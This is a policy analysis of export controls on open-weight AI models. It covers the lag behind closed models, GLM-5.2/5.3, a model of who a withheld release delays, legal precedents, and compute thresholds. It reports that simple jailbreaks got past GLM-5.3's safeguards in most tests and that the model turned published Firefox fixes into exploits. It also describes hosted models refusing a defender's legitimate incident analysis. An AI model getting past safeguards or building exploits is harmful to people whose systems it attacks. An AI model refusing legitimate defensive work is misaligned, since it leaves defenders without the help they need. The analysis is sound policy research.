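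Other groups have measured the gap more broadly or more recently. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to those of a model from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that research group's estimates, including Barry's newer one for cyber capabilities, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. The newest figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which identifies the first public closed model to reach the best open model's score on a general index.

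| Source | What it measured | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | General capability | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
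| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 3 months |

Some of the variation comes from timing, because the gap grows daily until the next strong open release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or not.

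It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. On cyber tasks, it seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures all exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

### Whose open models lead, and who uses them

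Chinese models currently lead among open models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, nearly three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo scored 323 and Kimi 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Judging by these scores, the futility argument seems mostly right about the models American companies actually publish. Stopping Amazon from posting Ergo would have withheld little that people couldn't get from Moonshot, unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous that a general index doesn't measure. But if Anthropic ever wanted to post Fable 5.2, blocking it would keep a much stronger model from the public, probably for some months.

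Chinese models' share of use is harder to measure than their share of downloads, which was 41 percent on Hugging Face. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles to find which language models researchers had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44 percent used an open-weight family. About three-fifths of those open-weight papers, or roughly a quarter of all the single-family papers, used Chinese models.

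However, much of this use is in China. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37 percent of papers with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open model. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9 percent used a Chinese open model and 18.5 percent used a non-Chinese one. Most people may therefore not switch to a foreign equivalent even when it is free to download, at least while they have alternatives.

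Businesses use open models heavily too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though the comparison is loose because the dates differ.

### GLM-5.2 and the June shutdown

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after the Commerce Department's June letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. CAISI dates the open-weight release to June 16. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and a license that lets anyone use and redistribute it. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes it as the kind of model that export controls were supposed to prevent and says it performs about as well as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

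The order didn't cause the release, because Z.ai can't have trained such a large model in a day. GLM-5.2 also wasn't equivalent to the models that Commerce had restricted. In its full assessment, CAISI called it "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and rated it below Opus 4.8. It looked stronger on narrower tests, perhaps because finding a vulnerability in a piece of code is only part of an attack.

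Commerce had not restricted Opus 4.8, so a foreign customer who lost Fable could have switched to it and still had a better model than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's advantage was that nobody could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to countries without a frontier developer, partly as a hedge against losing access to American models. The controls lasted only 18 days, so the episode is weak evidence about whether many customers would have moved to Chinese models for good.

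The release also doesn't prove that China could have built an equivalent on its own. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Graphistry is right, American companies might be able to slow their foreign competitors by making distillation harder. Controlling American open weights would be a poor way to do this, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were closed models.

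Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is better evidence for the futility argument. When AISI published its estimate, nobody knew whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that open models had done so. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic had let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, and the head start lasted about five months.

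Foreign laboratories may also hold models back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. China's draft controls would let officials delay a release too. Foreign availability therefore depends partly on decisions in Beijing, which the US government might be able to influence.

### Does a delay disarm defenders or give them time?

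Many security experts worry that restrictions mainly take tools away from defenders. Their best example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused requests containing real attack code. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

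The incident shows that a hosted model's safeguards can hinder a defender in an emergency. But a private copy for vetted organizations, or a hosted version with fewer refusals in emergencies, might have worked as well as a public model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a further objection from Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who thinks attackers such as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week, adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

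If Papadatos is right, a few months' delay is valuable because it lets defenders repair software before attackers have the same tools. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

That last step can be dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. A published fix shows where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to develop attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a victim visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. A head start therefore helps much less if fixes become public before they reach users, and developers may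 have to change how they ship fixes.

The months after GLM-5.3's release provide mixed evidence on how much harm the delay prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), AI researcher Lambert revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert had seen little public sign of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it. The disclosures are hard to interpret because a surge in known flaws can mean that defenders are finding them, attackers are, or both.

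### A model of who gets delayed

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this dispute mathematically. In the model, a laboratory has finished a dual-use AI system and can keep it hosted, give selected defenders early access before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Commey calculates each policy's welfare as its benefits minus its harms over time, with later years counting for less, and then subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses.

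The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. While the laboratory withholds the system, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S per year and defenders at a rate λ_D. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publication after *t* years adds to a group's capability only if the group has no substitute, so the group's expected gain is *q* × e^(−λt), where *q* is how useful the system is to that group.

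Commey's main result is that withholding a system gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the system is equally useful to both (*q* = 1), publication adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers with no other source gain the full 1, more than either group.

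The main result therefore doesn't settle whether to publish. In the model, withholding does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It also does better when a release would cause large irreversible losses, or when extra defenders would add little protection. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was the best option in 2.5 percent of cases when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38 percent when it was in the highest. That share fell from 25 percent in the quarter of cases where adversaries found substitutes most slowly to 13 percent in the quarter where they found them fastest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities, but they suggest that the number of casual attackers matters at least as much as what rival states can do.

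With the illustrative numbers, the best policy is to give defenders early access for 1.72 years and then publish. This only narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation.

The model fits foreign open releases imperfectly because it assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and rules out events that supply everyone at once. When Z.ai publishes an AI model, states, criminals and hospitals all get it on the same day. Withholding an equivalent American model after that protects hardly anyone, so the benefit of withholding it depends on how much defenders accomplish before that day.

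Another of Commey's formulas can help here. If defenders put protection in place at a rate μ per year, and everyone gets the system after τ years, the chance that a typical defender is protected before then, and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent model after six months (τ = 0.5) and λ_S is again 0.95. The chance is 60 percent if defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and 18 percent if they need two years (μ = 0.5). A six-month delay could therefore be very useful to a browser maker that updates automatically but nearly useless to a hospital with old equipment.

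### Copies and hardware

Once weights are public, an order to remove them can reach only some of the copies. Hugging Face would probably comply, but volunteers can run duplicate sites, or mirrors, in other countries. In a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to shut down. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights as a torrent. File size is only a minor obstacle, since at one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take about two and a half days to download over a 100-megabit connection.

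Running such a model is much harder than downloading it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 is smaller, but at one byte per weight it would still fill ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100s. Few hospitals or criminal gangs own that much hardware. American law doesn't restrict the download, so hardware currently keeps more people from running these models privately than the law does.

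Users who lack the hardware can still pay a hosting company to run the model. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models. Those prices would deter almost nobody. The need for hardware mainly pushes users toward hosts, which can monitor them.

This limit also weakens with time, because developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that is still true, by late 2027 people will be able to run something like today's best models at home, where no hosting provider can monitor their use.

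### What would settle the question

Benchmark gaps are easy to measure, but we can't infer from them how long a control delays any particular group. A state may have a stolen copy months before an open equivalent appears, while a hospital may need a year to start using one. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders each take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders then take to put protection in place, and how many attackers would gain the capability only through a public release.

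Some of this evidence could be collected. Investigators could record which model attackers used in each serious incident. The delay was probably worthwhile if attacks with open models rise sharply after a release like GLM-5.3 and mostly come from people who had no such tools before, but probably not if the attackers were already using stolen accounts or private models. Software makers could publish how many of the flaws found during a head start they had fixed by the day an open equivalent came out, and how many users had installed the fixes by then. To test the claim that restrictions disarm defenders, researchers could have response teams investigate the same incident with hosted and self-hosted models, then measure how often the hosted ones block legitimate work and how long it takes to get an exception.

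It would be harder to find out whether American restrictions slow foreign laboratories. Researchers could check whether the gap widens after American companies make distillation more difficult, though chip controls and China's own rules may change at the same time.

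## How law classifies a technology before it is shown to work

A control list describes items by features an exporter can measure, but an ability that nobody has demonstrated has no such features. Officials can write a much better entry if they wait for a demonstration. With open weights, however, the demonstration may come from someone who has already downloaded the model, when it is too late for a new control to prevent that download.

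Demonstrating a technology can mean showing that it works or using it to cause harm. American law often restricts technologies before anyone has misused them, but seldom before anyone has shown that they work. It comes closest to doing the latter in a 2018 statute on emerging technologies, a temporary class on the export control list, and the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons.

### The emerging-technology provision

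Section 1758 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817) requires the president to lead a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational," and it does not require proof that a technology works. The agencies must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. All three factors concern whether a control would be useful. A technology's danger bears on whether it is "essential," but the statute gives no test for that.

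Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must require a license at least for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. It can do this through interim controls, such as telling a particular company that it needs a license. Commerce cited this power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But the statute allows interim controls only for technology the agencies have already identified, and the identification process must include public notice and comment. A company that receives such a letter could reasonably ask when the notice and comment took place. BIS can skip this step for its ordinary export-control rules, so the procedure Congress set for the newest technologies is slower than the one for older technologies.

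Commerce also may not use the provision to control the "informational materials" that American sanctions law protects. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, Legion LegalTech has argued in its lawsuit that Fable is informational material. The argument seems at least as strong for weights that a developer wants to publish for anyone to study. If the courts accepted that argument, BIS would have to rely on its general power to list items.

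### Eight years of trying to list emerging technologies

BIS began with a request for comments, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which named 14 broad categories, including AI, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonics. The examples under AI included deep learning, machine translation, game playing and voice cloning. BIS also asked what "stage of development or maturity level" would justify considering a control, which is the central difficulty with AI models.

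BIS received 246 responses but still had no final list more than two years later, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a review for a commission that advises Congress on China. The first controls that BIS labeled as emerging technologies, in June 2020, covered 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons. These controls came from international talks and did not seem to match any of the 14 categories. Congress had also told an advisory committee to identify technologies that might appear over the next five or ten years, but the committee did not meet under that mandate until May 2020 and had reached no apparent conclusions a year later.

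In May 2022, BIS stopped trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational." It conceded in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal on marine toxins, that the sorting had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls." BIS wanted to list four natural poisons because new methods had made them easier to purify, and it published the final rule, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), about eight months later. It acted before the poisons had been misused, and it noted that one of them, brevetoxin, had no reported human deaths. But scientists already knew what the poisons did to nerves, livers and hearts.

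Quantum computing is a closer precedent for AI. Commerce announced controls in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), nearly six years after the 2018 notice. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Trade Compliance Flash*, connects the controls to the section 1758 mandate. One of the main reasons governments worry about quantum computers is that they might one day break the encryption in everyday use, but no quantum computer could do so in 2024. BIS could still write an entry because engineers can count a machine's qubits, its basic units of information, and measure their error rates.

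AI has probably turned out to be the most important technology in the 2018 notice, but BIS did not add an entry for model weights until January 2025, more than six years later, and never enforced it.

### A temporary entry for satellite-image software

In 2012, BIS created a faster procedure for controlling unlisted items. If Commerce, Defense and State agree that an item "may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage," or that foreign policy justifies a control, BIS can put it in a temporary class called 0Y521. The Y stands for the letter of the product group, so software goes under 0D521. The classification lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice if the government has proposed a matching control to an international body such as Wassenaar. After that, BIS can renew it only if a senior official finds that the national interest requires it. If the classification expires, the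 item becomes EAR99.

The word "may" makes this an easy test to meet, and the procedure is quick. BIS issued *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) on January 6, 2020, and the rule took effect the same day, before the public could comment. It required a license for every destination except Canada. The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI often used on images, to analyze geographic images and three-dimensional maps made of points. The software also had to do all of the following:

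- let a user pick out objects such as vehicles or houses through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
- adjust the examples of the chosen object for differences in scale, color and rotation;
- train the network on the examples;
- find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The rule would not have covered a program that did everything on the list except provide a graphical interface. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised clients that the rule was "not an overarching restriction on the export of AI software," though it did cover source code shown to foreign staff. The description is so specific that somebody had presumably already built such a program, in which case BIS was again acting after the technology worked but before it was misused.

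The entry outlasted its first year because Wassenaar members had not decided on it. BIS explains in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) that the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that BIS renewed the entry both times and planned to try again at the 2022 meeting. BIS's table of temporary items lists January 6, 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99 and shows no later renewal, so the control presumably ended then.

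BIS was right that the general capability would matter, since armies now use AI to find targets in satellite and drone images. But this entry probably did not keep the capability from anyone, because it covered only one way of building such a tool.

The class could still be useful for AI models. An entry in BIS's table can identify an item by model number, so BIS could name an unreleased model without describing what it can do. That would solve the drafting problem for a year or so, but it would not stop the developer from publishing the weights, because the published exclusion would still apply.

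### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy. Such data is "born secret," or classified from conception, and only the Energy Department can declassify it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. *Born Classified*, by the lawyer James Goodale (1979), points out that the government need not show that an official classified the information or that anybody leaked it. Congress classified the whole subject in advance, so a new idea within it is classified immediately.

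To stop someone from publishing the data, the government must also show that the person had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It tried to show this in the 1979 *Progressive* case, which concerned Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the magazine said that everything in the article was publicly available. The government replied that even public facts could become secret when a writer combined them. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article's main design ideas were not in the public literature.

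In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren accepted that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions for about a year. Warren found that the government had shown the required grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and he blocked the article's publication.

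The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. During that time, the defendants argued that "the secret is out" because the article's three key concepts were already public, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government dropped the case after others printed the information. India and North Korea have since said they tested hydrogen bombs, but there is no public evidence that either learned anything important from Morland.

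Even this rule did not classify a technology before it was shown to work. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb about 26 years before the *Progressive* case. The act covers untested ideas, but they belong to a field whose danger had already been demonstrated.

Mark and Scher treat the act as a precedent for classifying AI research. An equivalent definition for AI would be harder to write because bomb design data is mostly useful for designing bombs, whereas a better training method helps a translation program as much as it helps a model that can design viruses.

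### When acting before proof pays

Warren justified the order by a "disparity of risk." He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, a mistake people could later correct, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

Let *p* be the probability that a model really has a dangerous capability. If it doesn't, a control is needless and people lose a benefit *B*. If it does, the control prevents harm *H*, which is what remains after subtracting the good the dangerous model would also have done. On average, the control prevents *pH* of harm and costs (1 − *p*)*B*. It pays when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

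*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose publishing a harmless model would be worth $10 billion and publishing a dangerous one would do a net $30 billion of harm. A permanent control is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10/40, or 25 percent. If officials put that chance at 10 percent, the control would cost $9 billion on average to prevent an average of $3 billion of harm, so they should allow the release if their only other option is a permanent control.

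They can usually also hold the model back for a while. Suppose a six-month hold costs $1 billion and lets testers find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. The hold is worth its cost if *p* is above 1/31, or about 3 percent, so at 10 percent it is clearly worthwhile.

If the model is hosted and switching it off at the first sign of trouble would prevent 80 percent of the harm, an early hold would prevent only the remaining $6 billion in harm. The table compares these cases with another in which testers miss half of the dangerous models.

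| Decision | *B* ($ billion) | *H* ($ billion) | Pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent control on open weights | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Six-month hold on open weights, perfect tests | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Six-month hold on open weights, tests miss half | 1 | 15 | About 6% |
| Six-month hold on a hosted model, perfect tests | 1 | 6 | 14% |

If an open-weight model and a hosted model each have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, officials should hold the open-weight model but let the developer launch the hosted one, even if the two are equally capable. The only reason to treat them differently is that the hosted release can be undone.

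*H* must count only the harm that the control itself would prevent. Warren weighed the possibility of nuclear annihilation, but the order could prevent only whatever part of that risk came from one article, and only until somebody else printed the same ideas. Similarly, holding back an American model prevents little harm if a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent within a few months, the usual lag for open models. But the foreign model would also replace some of the lost benefit, so *B* would fall too. If both fell by half, the threshold would stay the same, although less would be at stake. The threshold rises if attackers switch to the foreign model more readily than hospitals and businesses do.

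Officials who are unsure of *H* can apply the same rule using its average, but that average may depend almost entirely on an unlikely disaster. Suppose a dangerous model would probably do $5 billion of harm but has a 10 percent chance of doing $255 billion. The average is $30 billion, as in the example. If the chance of the disaster is 1 percent, the average falls to $7.5 billion, and the threshold for a six-month hold with perfect tests rises from 3 percent to about 12 percent. Two officials who agree that *p* is 10 percent could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the chance of a disaster that neither has seen.

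The formula can justify holding back almost any model if someone assumes a large enough *H*. It also implies that good decisions will often look like mistakes. If officials rightly hold back every model with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, about 19 out of 20 of those models will turn out not to be dangerous.

### The argument for classifying early

The best argument for early classification is that a control on open weights may have no effect if it comes late. Governments usually act after something has gone wrong. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. Regulators could still make later flights safer, but they can't do anything comparable about weights that people have already copied.

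The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) made a similar complaint about export controls in a report under its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, saying that BIS "fails to impose controls on emerging technology until that technology is being weaponized." Its examples included controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, which came only after officials discovered that American technology had helped China develop hypersonic weapons. The committee also objected that section 1758 had produced "zero foundational technology controls." The examples of late action are stronger evidence than that count, which partly reflects BIS's decision to stop distinguishing foundational technologies from emerging ones. Late controls are less of a problem for chips than for open-weight models, because a government can still stop the next shipment of chips.

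Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any law required it. In February 1940, more than five years before the first atomic test, Leo Szilard began withholding results that might help Germany build a bomb. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, the most important paper withheld was probably one showing that carbon, such as graphite, would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water, and never obtained enough of it. Publication might not have changed the outcome, but a rule that applied only after a bomb had been shown to work would not have kept the paper secret.

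### The argument for waiting

The best argument against early classification is that officials have no reliable way to estimate *p*, or even to specify what they are controlling. The physicists in 1940 had a specific theory of how a bomb would work and knew which measurement mattered, but in 2018 BIS could name only broad fields such as deep learning and language processing. Controlling those fields would have burdened researchers in translation, medicine and many other areas without singling out the models that later worried officials. Much of the work was also public or fundamental research, and BIS said in its notice that it did not want to bring such research under the EAR.

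BIS avoided writing too broad a control on the satellite-image software, but only by describing a particular program in such detail that the control did not cover alternatives. An entry for an undemonstrated capability is likely either to cover a large field that is mostly harmless or to cover one known product and miss the next. BIS's present practice seems to reflect this problem, since its Emerging Technology Division assesses how mature a technology is, along with American leadership, supply chains and foreign availability.

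Early controls are also hard to correct. An attack may reveal that officials were wrong to allow a dangerous model, but if they block a harmless one, outsiders can't study it and may never learn that it was safe. The officials can then go on believing that the control prevented a disaster. An expiration date helps because officials have to give a reason for renewing the control, as BIS did each January for the satellite-image software until the entry apparently lapsed. Restricted Data has no expiration date and stays secret until the government decides to release it.

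## Training compute and other stand-ins for capability

Officials deciding whether to act before a model is proven dangerous need to estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they use proxies, which are properties that tend to rise with capability and that a company can measure or plan in advance. The most common proxy is training compute, which developers budget before a training run begins.

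### Counting the operations

The AI Diffusion Rule's formula, about six operations per weight for each training token, is the usual estimate for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold that BIS and the Chinese ministries both chose. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of that size.

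Outsiders who don't know the number of tokens can estimate compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses a developer's own figure where there is one and estimates the rest. Much of the public data is estimated because the leading laboratories usually keep their figures secret.

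### The argument for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly treat compute as a rough filter rather than a measure of danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) summarizes Heim and Koessler's 2024 argument that compute correlates with capability and is easy to count, so it can pick out the models that deserve a closer look. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also argues that a threshold easily identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly." A threshold also spares most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

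Training compute is a decent guide to what the best models will be able to do, but a poor guide to what any particular model can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, far more than the gains from better techniques. But it also finds that individual models differ enormously in how efficiently they use compute. On math, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 186 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

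This supports using a compute threshold to decide which models to test. It gives much less support to a rule like 4E091, under which reaching 10^26 operations triggered the license requirement itself and a harmless model could not be exempted through testing.

If the threshold only triggers tests, a false alarm takes some of a company's time and money, but a dangerous model below the threshold goes untested. Officials can't correct that mistake once the weights are public, so it would make sense to set a lower threshold for open-weight releases than for hosted models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers 10^24 FLOP the most cautious of three options, but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily.

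### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes post-training. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov points out that because McCandlish said only "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

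In 2024, BIS proposed making companies report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that public data suggested no commercially available model had reached that level. Entry 4E091 later used the same number, but even if BIS had enforced it, it might not have covered most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the world's leading laboratories. BIS's count could be higher than Anthropic's, though, because of BIS's rule on synthetic data.

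McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected on November 30 that this would burden smaller companies, and that he estimated that the leading models used about 10^27. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers because its training is more efficient, but Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures either.

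### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*r*^*t* in *t* years. If *r* is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations when BIS set its threshold, almost exactly two years ago, now takes 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25.

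The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the analysis found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

Most newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score, *C*. They then assumed that

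*C* = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much capability extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

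That number depends heavily on *k*, which came from only three families of Llama models. Taken separately, the families imply annual factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) counts all stages of training and gives a best guess of a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy." MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model has needed to reach a given score, probably the most relevant measure for a control meant to stop a known capability from spreading. It forecasts a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

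Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 when training data and model size are held fixed, a condition that excludes much of what developers improve.

| Source | Annual factor | Operations needed after two years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
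| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10^24 |
| MIRI | 20 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI's estimate is probably the best one to use, since it draws on most of the others and includes the later stages of training. But its interval is so wide that it gives officials very little guidance. After two years, the compute needed could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 600-fold range. At the central figure of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100s could do the training in about a month.

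If the annual factor is 3, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would roughly undo the erosion since January 2025. If it is 10, the cut would undo only one year's erosion and leave the new threshold a year out of date.

The erosion may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work like this, they mainly help companies that already have a lot of compute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks that better training data also explains much of the progress, and better data may help small developers as much as large ones.

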